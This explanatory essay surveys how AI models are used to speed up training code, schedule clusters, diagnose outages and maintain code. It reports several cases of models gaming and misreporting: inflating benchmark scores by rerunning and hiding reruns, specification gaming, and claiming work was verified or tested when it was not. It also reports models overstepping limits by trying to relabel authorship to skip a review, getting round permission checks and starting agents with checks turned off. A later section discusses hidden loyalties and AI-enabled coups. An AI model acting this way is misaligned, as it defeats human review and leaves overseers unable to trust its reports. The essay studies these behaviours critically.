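A search can only be as good as its simulator. The simulator for expert balancing has 168 lines of code, which is enough to count tokens per GPU but leaves out much of a real serving engine. *Let the Barbarians In* acknowledges this problem and notes that how much detail a simulator needs depends on what the search is allowed to change. For example, if a simulator ignores network delays, a search can find policies that send data back and forth with no apparent penalty.

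The team suggests testing in stages, as AlphaEvolve can, starting with a rough cost model and moving through more detailed simulators to the real system. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a simulator of language model serving must predict response times and throughput accurately, run fast enough for a search to call it repeatedly, and let users swap in new scheduling policies without rewriting it. It should also give the same answer every time, so that a better score reflects a better policy and not random variation.

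Google had the strongest answer to this objection, because it measured the Borg rule on its real machines and got the result the simulator had predicted. Few others have done this. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that research on AI-designed scheduling relies largely on simulation. Some of the studies it covers include tests on real clusters, but only the AlphaEvolve study reports use in production.

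Even an accurate simulator tests rules on past workloads, so a rule tuned on last month's jobs may do badly when users change their habits or a company installs new machines. In one Berkeley test, a spot-machine policy developed on one pattern of machine availability did worse on others. Using more varied traces reduced the problem. The search also achieved a smaller cost reduction when given detailed results for every trace (10.2%) than when given only the five worst cases (13.0%). The team attributes this difference to overfitting.

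The usual safeguard is to keep some workloads out of the search, as Google did. The Berkeley team ran its spot-machine search on 30% of the traces, then scored the final policy on the full set. The full set apparently includes that 30%, so the 6% average does not come entirely from new data.

In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Brooker (2025) points out that people have been overfitting to benchmarks for decades. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agrees with the Berkeley team that AI will work best where tests are reliable, but worries about which problems researchers will choose: "Hill climbing is only useful if we're climbing the right hill". The team expects AI to give researchers more time to select and define problems. Brooker replies that academic research is already short of good problems, partly because academics are cut off from the customers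 who use these systems, and that easy optimization could produce many more papers with less insight.

### Finding a rule and running a scheduler

Writing the rule is only part of the work, even in research. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students, who spent 21.5% of their research time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. ADRS automates those two stages. If it cut the time they take to zero and left the other stages unchanged, a project would go about 1.7 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The students would still have to choose the problem, build the simulator and write the paper.

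Running a scheduler also involves work that no such survey covers. Google's engineers decided to treat Borg's problem as packing processors and memory, built the simulator, rolled out the new rule and measured its effect. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve one function within this system. The engineers also had to cache the results of the model that predicts the lifetimes of virtual machines, because the largest groups of machines needed more predictions than the system could easily supply. The scheduler uses those predictions for placing new jobs, for maintenance and for consolidating scattered free space.

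Some newer systems give AI a continuing role. *Autopoiesis* (2026) describes a serving system in which a language model rewrites the scheduling policy as the workload changes. In a test on a Swiss AI Center deployment that serves several language models on a mix of GPUs, the AI-written policy took 121.8 seconds to plan and rearrange the models, compared with 187.5 seconds for a fixed policy, and had the lowest serving latency. OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 Sol to study live traffic and test routing rules, which is closer to day-to-day operation, but the company has not said how much Sol does without an engineer's approval.

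## Faster training code and the pace of AI progress

AI companies also use their models to speed up the code that trains new models. If each model does this better than the last, AI development could speed itself up. Scores on tests of this work have risen more than tenfold in a year. However, the tests start from slow code, and faster code is only one of the things that make AI better.

### Anthropic's training test

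Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small language model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. The average for Mythos Preview excludes runs in which it moved work outside the timer.

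Anthropic later found a flaw in the test. The training time depends on the processor in the machine that runs it, and earlier runs had used several different types. In June 2026 the company tested ten models again on one type, with about 30 attempts each. An attempt's speedup is the original training time divided by the fastest time that passed every correctness test, and the score is the average over all attempts. Anthropic lists these scores, among others:

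| Model | Earlier score | Score on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.50 | 6.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 69.61 |

The earlier score for Mythos Preview doesn't match the 51.91 in its system card, which is the source of the "about 52 times" figure. The trend holds whichever score is right, since Mythos Preview still scored 15 times as high as Opus 4 on fixed hardware. Mythos 5 scored only 14% higher than Mythos Preview.

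Opus 4.8 scored well below the older Opus 4.7 because it usually judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up optimization and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the test measures persistence as well as skill.

### The kernel task

In a companion test, the model tries to speed up a kernel, and the result is its best speedup on a hard version of the task. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with 40 hours.

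| Model | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431 |

These results come from Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Alongside the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 reached 427 with an experimental scaffold, compared with 190 with the standard one. Changing the scaffold helped the older model about as much as replacing it with Mythos 5 would have.

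The human-hour estimates also show that returns shrink quickly. A person needs eight hours to make the kernel 200 times as fast, then another 32 hours to speed it up by a further factor of 1.5.

Mythos 5 passed the human benchmarks on every task in Anthropic's research suite except the Novel Compiler test, where it scored 85.3%, below the benchmark of 90%. Anthropic still publishes the scores to compare models, but no longer uses them to judge whether a model could automate AI research.

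### Why the multiples do not carry over to frontier training

A speedup depends as much on the starting code as on the finished code. Suppose a training step has a roofline time of 10 ms (all the times here are invented):

| | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned code | 1,000 ms | 20 ms | 50 times |
| Tuned code | 25 ms | 20 ms | 1.25 times |

Both end up equally fast. The tuned code started at 40% of the roofline, so even a perfect rewrite of the same calculation could make it only 2.5 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a kernel that an AI makes 431 times as fast must have started below 0.3% of its roofline, unless the AI also found a way to do less work.

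Companies that spend heavily on training have already tuned their main kernels, which is why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Anthropic warns that the multiples it reports are not real-world training speedups, but considers them useful for comparing models with one another and with a skilled person on the same task.

Researchers can also compare models by how much time they save users. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so participants were about 1.8 times as fast with the newer model.

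### Code that people have already tuned

The nanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have been competing at it since 2024. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The starting code took about 45 minutes, and by mid-2025 the record was under three minutes. The improvements included faster kernels, better training methods and changes to the model. One early record came from adopting Muon, the weight-update method that later appeared in D2K-Bench.

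In 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities turned 19 of the records into the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark. An AI agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also got hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The models of the time struggled even with detailed hints, although people had already found every improvement and shown that it worked.

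Newer models are much better at the engineering, and the competition has become a standard way to test them. METR (2026) used a low-budget version as one of five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

A similar contest uses CIFAR, a collection of small labeled images. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set the best result. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the leading solution, so they worked from an older one. Most of their gains came from cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75, a 7% to 14% reduction that required no new idea. Fable introduced changes that the earlier models hadn't found, but as the post's title suggests, it also engaged in specification gaming, meeting a task's literal rules while defeating their purpose.

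Prime Intellect ran autonomous research experiments with models such as Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In earlier runs, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on changes that others had already proposed. This time the company cut off their internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

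### Faster execution and better methods

Training time can be written as

training time = operations needed / operations per second

A faster kernel raises the number of operations per second, but only up to the hardware's limit. That limit doesn't apply to better training methods, which reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same quality. Most of the results in Anthropic's tests could come from either kind of improvement, but a long-running AI company has much more to gain from new methods than from further tuning its best kernels.

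In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent such a method. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method for training a language model further, and asked them to develop a better one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

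Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar running times and counted only the gain achieved within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping whichever scored highest by chance, much as Mythos Preview had done with its kernel timings. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own reruns entirely.

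Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Exposure to the idea helped, but neither model matched the original result, so implementation was also still a bottleneck. Epoch has tried only one invention so far, and another might be easier or harder to find.

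*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar split. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, according to the papers' own authors.

In a more favorable example, Anthropic's agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, a problem with a clear score. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production models.

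Clear scores seem to explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because Epoch's task also had a clear score. Anthropic investigated staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### How gains could compound

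In the feedback argument, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. Suppose a new model makes research faster by an amount *g*, and this leads to another gain *r* times as large, then another *r* times as large as that. The total is

g × (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = g / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

With a first gain of 10%, the results are:

| *r* | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% |
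| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 1 or more | No limit within the formula |

A one-time saving therefore doesn't create runaway progress by itself. Runaway progress depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. Three factors tend to limit *r*.

Hardware limits are clearest for kernels. Once code runs close to its roofline, further progress has to come from better methods or from more or faster chips.

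Returns also diminish. In Amazon's kernel search, most of the gain came from the earliest candidates. Research may follow a similar pattern, since people tend to find the easier ideas first. Anthropic expects that doubling its staff or their productivity would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two. A more capable model could partly make up for this by finding ideas that earlier models missed.

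The compute available for experiments also limits the pace of progress. A method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. Writing the code for a test in an hour instead of a week saves little time if the team then waits a month for GPUs.

Faster kernels do ease this last limit. If they let a company run 25% more experiments on the same chips, that has much the same effect as buying 25% more chips for research.

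### From productivity to progress

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4-fold. The company estimated that a gain of this size would less than double the pace of overall AI progress, because research also depends on compute. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

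Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objects to both figures in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It points out that Anthropic did not publish the survey question, and that "4 times as productive" can mean several things. Someone might need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, but might have taken on some of those tasks only because AI made them quick.

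Redwood prefers a stricter measure, which is how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to do equally well without AI. Redwood's own rough guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55 times.

To convert this into progress, Redwood uses a simple model:

research speed = labor speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

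The second line reflects its view that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. If labor speed rises to 4 and compute stays at 1, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If labor speed rises only to the guessed 1.55, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast.

For kernels, the compute term is the interesting one. Running 25% more experiments on the same chips would make research about 11% faster (1.25^0.45).

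Redwood considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Labor exponent | Progress with 4× labor speed | Labor speed needed for 2× progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

The exponent would have to be about 0.25, below Redwood's range, to match Anthropic's 40-fold requirement. The model covers only the immediate effect and leaves out diminishing returns, which could slow progress again as ideas become harder to find.

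Anthropic later reported that 130 research staff polled in March 2026 also gave a median estimate of about a fourfold gain. Anthropic said the true gain was probably somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had found that people judge such gains poorly.

An increase in code output can overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, if engineers spend half their time on other work that nothing can replace or shorten, even instant coding can only double their useful output. Some of the extra code may therefore be worth much less than the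 code they wrote before. Reviewing the extra code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### METR's estimate of the pace

In November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR published a more direct estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Its main finding, as summarized by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

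Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. In Redwood's model, that requires a labor speedup of about 4.2 times, close to the figure Redwood found hard to believe in the spring. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's models have improved since April, which could explain part of the difference. But METR's estimate is hard to reconcile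 with Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace would take a 40-fold productivity gain, unless productivity has also risen about tenfold.

Anthropic's published view changed more slowly. With Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it still saw no dramatic acceleration caused by AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

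Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that analysis is among the redacted parts. The benchmark index combines every source of improvement, so it cannot show how much came from faster training code and how much from better methods. In June, Anthropic said AI helped it mainly with engineering execution, not research judgment, which fits the tests by Epoch and others.

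## Diagnosing and repairing a running AI cluster

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and some chips will fail during the run. Ordinary software handles most failures by restarting the job. AI models now help diagnose unexpected failures, which is harder. Most of the evidence on how well they do this comes from Anthropic's use of its own models.

### What breaks, and how often

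Meta published an unusually detailed record in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 |
| Other | 78 |

The last group includes six cases of silent data corruption, in which a GPU produced wrong numbers without reporting an error.

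The run stopped about once every 3.1 hours, although the individual chips were fairly reliable. Over about 21 million GPU-hours, there was one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, which is almost six years of a single GPU's time. But the GPUs constantly exchange results during training, so one failure can stop them all. At the same rate per GPU-hour, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

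To limit the work lost to failures, a training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. Suppose it saves one every 20 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart. Each failure then wastes an average of 20 minutes, 10 redoing lost work and 10 restarting. With a failure every 3.1 hours, that is about 11% of the time. Saving every five minutes would reduce the loss to about 7%, not counting the time the extra saves take.

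Meta kept its run productive more than 90% of the time, and its engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Routine recovery was therefore largely automatic in 2024, without help from a language model. Engineers are still needed for the failures that a restart doesn't fix, such as a bug that crashes the job again each time. Handling one of these usually takes four steps:

1. Detection: someone or something notices that the system isn't working properly.
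2. Diagnosis: the team finds the cause.
3. Repair or rollback: the team fixes the fault or returns to the last version that worked. It often rolls back first and looks for the cause later.
4. Prevention: the team changes the code, tests or alarms so that the same thing doesn't happen again.

### Detection: a release that looked healthy

A partial failure is harder to notice than a crashed job because it may produce errors that nobody is counting. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes how the model missed a partial failure.

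An engineer switched on a change to a live service and asked Claude to watch it. Claude searched the logs for one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. After about six minutes, it reported no sign of errors. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off, though it left that decision to the engineer.

Claude then estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the true figure was around a million. It had counted only requests with a log entry that the system writes when a request finishes normally. The worst-affected requests had no such entry because users gave up on them or they hit a one-hour limit.

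Claude also blamed the change for an unrelated alert. The engineer doubted this, and the timestamps showed that the alert had gone off three and a half minutes before the change went live. By Claude's count, this was the third time in the review that the engineer's doubts had uncovered a real mistake.

Claude could have avoided these mistakes without deep knowledge of the system by listing every type of error, comparing the number of requests that started with the number that finished, and reading the time of the alert. An experienced engineer might also forget one of these checks, but Claude's confident report gave the person in charge a reason to leave a faulty change running.

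Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model reported a training run as complete, with 100% of the planned data processed. When the user doubted this, Claude reread the figure and identified it as the run's target, not its progress. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was also too high for a finished run.

### Diagnosis: the crashing training jobs

Anthropic's best example of AI diagnosis began with a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. As Anthropic told it in June 2026, an engineer pointed Claude at the problem while it was happening and gave it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude then worked through four steps:

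1. It examined the jobs that were running.
2. It changed one environment setting at a time to see which one mattered.
3. It traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, an option that engineers use to get extra information about a program, and reproduced the crash reliably.
4. It confirmed a fix.

The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour working days, Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast.

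Reproducing the crash was the most important step. If a job crashes whenever the flag is on and runs whenever it is off, with everything else unchanged, the flag is almost certainly involved. Each test has a clear result, like the correctness tests in a kernel search. A fault that appears once a week on one of 10,000 machines would be much harder to find this way, because a single successful run would prove very little.

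Anthropic chose this case to illustrate its hardest category of work, open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on such problems in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted a success only if Claude had clearly done the task without needing correction. The figure covers all kinds of open-ended engineering, so the success rate for cluster failures could be higher or lower.

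Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for instance while trying to work out why a training run kept crashing. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A judge model that was given the outcome of each session rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude may be more useful for giving a second opinion to someone who is stuck than for leading an investigation.

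### Explanations without tests

Claude does not always test its explanations as it did with the crashing jobs. In one case from the Mythos Preview card, a user was simplifying code that sent messages to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use Claude. The code added a dummy reply, "Acknowledged.", after certain messages, and the user asked whether this was necessary.

In Anthropic's account, Claude first said that the API didn't need the dummy reply and that it was probably there to improve caching. It then changed its mind and said the API would reject two user messages in a row, based on a line it remembered from outdated documentation. When the user asked for a test, which Claude could have run at the start, Claude sent two such messages and the API accepted them.

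During an outage, a wrong explanation like either of these could lead engineers to repair the wrong part. Anthropic said several of its employees had already been working on such problems for months, and that it did not expect better prompting or more persistent feedback to solve them in general.

Mythos 5 had the same weakness. Anthropic looked for problems in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version and grouped what it found:

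| Problem | Uses affected |
|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

The most common problem affected about 4.6% of uses. That rate is low for a coding assistant whose user checks the results, but would be harder to accept in a system that repairs a cluster unsupervised. Claude also searched for the problems, so the counts leave out any mistakes it failed to recognize.

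In one of the three cases of fabrication, Claude was testing a new feature for storing passwords and other credentials. It reported that the system might use the wrong credential if two stores held credentials with the same name. It had opened a session to test this but had done nothing in it.

### Tests of diagnosis

Researchers can also measure diagnosis on past or artificial failures. Three public benchmarks use ordinary cloud software instead of training clusters:

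- *OpenRCA* (2025) has 335 failures from three business software systems. The model searches through logs and other measurements for the part that failed, the time and the reason.
- IBM's *ITBench* (2025) includes faults that researchers create in a running system, which the agent has to diagnose and repair.
- Microsoft's *AIOpsLab* (2025) also uses a running system, and has separate tasks for detecting a fault, locating it, explaining it and repairing it.

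Models did badly on these benchmarks when they first appeared. The best score on OpenRCA was 11.3%, from Claude 3.5 with a purpose-built agent, and agents resolved 13.8% of ITBench's reliability scenarios. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

Anthropic has a newer and more relevant test, CoBench, based on problems its own engineers have solved. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before anyone had found the root cause. The model has to find it, and another model grades its answer against the engineers' answer.

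*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and does not plan to release it.

| | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Minimum that Anthropic expects of a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so a model would probably score higher on all of the company's past failures. Leaving them out should have lowered Mythos Preview's score more than other models' scores, yet Mythos 5 still did worse. Mythos 5 had scored higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, so a model that is better overall is not always better at diagnosis.

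In September, Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat higher than Mythos 5 but slightly below Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's staff still found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored below its ability because it ran shorter investigations during the test, much as Opus 4.8 stopped early in the training-speed test.

CoBench is a limited guide to real incidents because it includes only problems that people solved. It also gives the model records of a system, so the model apparently can't test a cause the way Claude did when it found the debugging flag, by changing a setting and seeing whether a job still crashed.

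### Repair and rollback

Even after a correct diagnosis, the repair can cause a second incident. The safest repair is often a rollback, because the old version has already worked. If engineers put each change behind a switch, as in the release that Claude was watching, they can undo it in seconds. Undoing a change is harder if the new version has deleted data or saved checkpoints in a format that the old version can't read.

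Whoever repairs a system also has to run it afterward. In another example from the Mythos 5 card, Claude rebuilt a workflow for reporting revenue and told the user that the result was "verified end-to-end". It had checked the code and the permissions but had not run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it.

A person usually has to approve a permanent code change before it goes into use. At Anthropic, a change written by an agent needed two approvals in at least one case in June. The user had told Claude that getting a set of changes accepted was urgent. In its notes from earlier work, Claude had written that it should list the user as the author of such changes, because then one approval was enough. It tried to do this, but a permission check blocked it.

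Claude was trying to finish the job, and people are also tempted to skip reviews during an outage. But the rule exists so that someone reviews an agent's code before it runs. The rule doesn't work if the model can change the name on the code, so the check has to be enforced by software that the model cannot alter.

Agents working at the same time can also interfere with one another. In one session, Claude overwrote a change that another copy of Claude had made to the same code. In another session, Claude accidentally shut down its own command shell, then recovered.

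By September, Anthropic was seeing fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1, which it attributed to better alignment and tighter controls on destructive tools. The largest remaining group of related problems involved Claude destroying its own work. Anthropic also caught the model getting around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the model replies that Anthropic monitored. This rate can't be compared directly with the nine workarounds in 886 uses, because a single session can contain hundreds of replies.

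### Prevention: 800 fixes to API errors

AI's clearest advantage may be in maintenance that people never get around to. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a little over one working day per fix, a plausible pace for someone who has to understand unfamiliar code each time.

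Nobody would have spent four years on these errors, so the work did not replace a person's job. This kind of task suits an AI well because it has many separate faults, a clear way to count the remaining errors and little need to choose between goals. The agents that wrote a C compiler also did best while they had hundreds of separate failing tests.

Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this on old changes, Claude caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Human engineers had missed those bugs. Anthropic does not say how often Claude raised false alarms, which matter because engineers stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

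As of May 2026, Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. Mowshowitz takes the August report to imply that people no longer do most of the company's code reviews. If the same kind of model writes a change, reviews it and monitors it after deployment, it may miss the same problem at more than one stage.

### Can a model replace an entry-level engineer?

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it surveyed 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave a 50% chance that it could do so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

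Even if the survey's 18 respondents had been a random sample, one answer in 18 would be consistent with anywhere from under 1% to 27% of all staff holding that view. The question also covered research and engineering in general, not running clusters specifically.

The respondents' list of weaknesses is more informative. It included difficulty managing a vague task for a week without supervision, understanding the organization's priorities, checking work and following instructions. All of these skills matter in a serious outage, when an engineer may have to decide which of several failing jobs to save first.

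An earlier survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its assessment of that model mainly on the survey, because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic judged, mainly from its staff's daily experience with the models, that neither Mythos 5 nor 5.1 was close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. Mowshowitz writes that substantial numbers of engineers have started to say AI could replace junior employees within several months, but gives no count.

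### Which steps still need people

Some steps need people because AI can't yet do them reliably, and others because companies have decided to keep a person in charge:

| Step | What a person does | Inability or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a broken GPU or cable | Goes to the machine and swaps the part | Inability, for software alone |
| Getting access | Decides which systems and data the model may use | Choice |
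| Setting priorities | Decides which job or service to save first | Partly inability, since staff report that models misjudge priorities |
| Checking the explanation | Asks for a test and notices what doesn't add up | Mostly inability |
| Rolling back | Decides how much damage justifies it | Choice, in the release that Claude was watching |
| Approving a permanent fix | Reads the change and takes responsibility for it | Choice, based partly on known mistakes |

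When a machine breaks, software can remove it from the job and continue on a spare, so recovery does not have to wait for a technician to replace the part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has dealt with hardware failures of this kind while supervising the training of its own draft model.

Access is the easiest of these limits to remove. Claude could find the faulty flag only after Anthropic gave it permission to work on the live cluster. Anthropic was more careful when Mythos Preview was new, and held a 24-hour review to make sure the model would not damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely.

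Companies can also keep a person in charge who can no longer do the job. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer who hasn't worked on a system for months may approve whatever the model suggests. In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the engineer repeatedly noticed that Claude's account didn't make sense. A company that wants human approval to catch the model's mistakes therefore has to keep some engineers familiar with the system, even if the model handles most incidents faster.

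### Why it matters who does the work

Some researchers care about this for political as well as practical reasons. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group controlling those systems may no longer need their consent.

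Suppose the leaders of a company training a powerful model wanted to give it a hidden loyalty to themselves. Today they would need engineers to keep the training run going, and an engineer investigating a crash might come across strange data or an unexplained job. That person could ask questions, resign or tell the board. If AI agents diagnosed every crash and approved every fix, far fewer people would have a chance to notice. Requiring two people to approve an agent's changes makes it harder for one person to alter the system alone, unless that person can also change that requirement.

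One objection is that a company's leaders would still depend on technicians to replace parts, power companies to supply electricity, and chipmakers to deliver new hardware. They also couldn't take over a country just because their cluster runs smoothly, since they would still face courts, armed forces and the public.

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI replacing people in many institutions at once, including the armed forces. The objection is strong against a claim they don't make, that automating cluster work would be enough for a coup. But some people on the list are better able to act as a check than others. A technician replacing a cable or a power company supplying electricity can't tell what the chips are computing, while an engineer with access to the logs and training data might be able to. Losing those engineers would therefore remove some of the people best placed to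 notice misuse, even though many others could still refuse to help.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup and to have models examined for hidden loyalties. A model that refused could replace part of the check that engineers now provide, but its refusal would be less independent than a person's because the company's leaders control the model's training.

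## Maintaining the open-source projects that AI runs on

Anthropic can decide how much of its cluster work to give to Claude. Open-source projects such as PyTorch, vLLM, Triton, LLVM and Linux have less control, because anyone can send them a change and a limited number of maintainers have to deal with it. AI has made changes much quicker to write, but someone still has to decide whether to accept them and then maintain them for years.

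### What maintainers do

Besides writing code, maintainers do several other jobs:

- **Triage:** They sort reports of faults, ask for missing details and decide which ones are urgent.
- **Review:** They read proposed changes, called pull requests, and ask for corrections.
- **Compatibility:** They keep existing programs working as the project changes. Linux's developers, for example, treat an update that breaks a working program as a fault in Linux.
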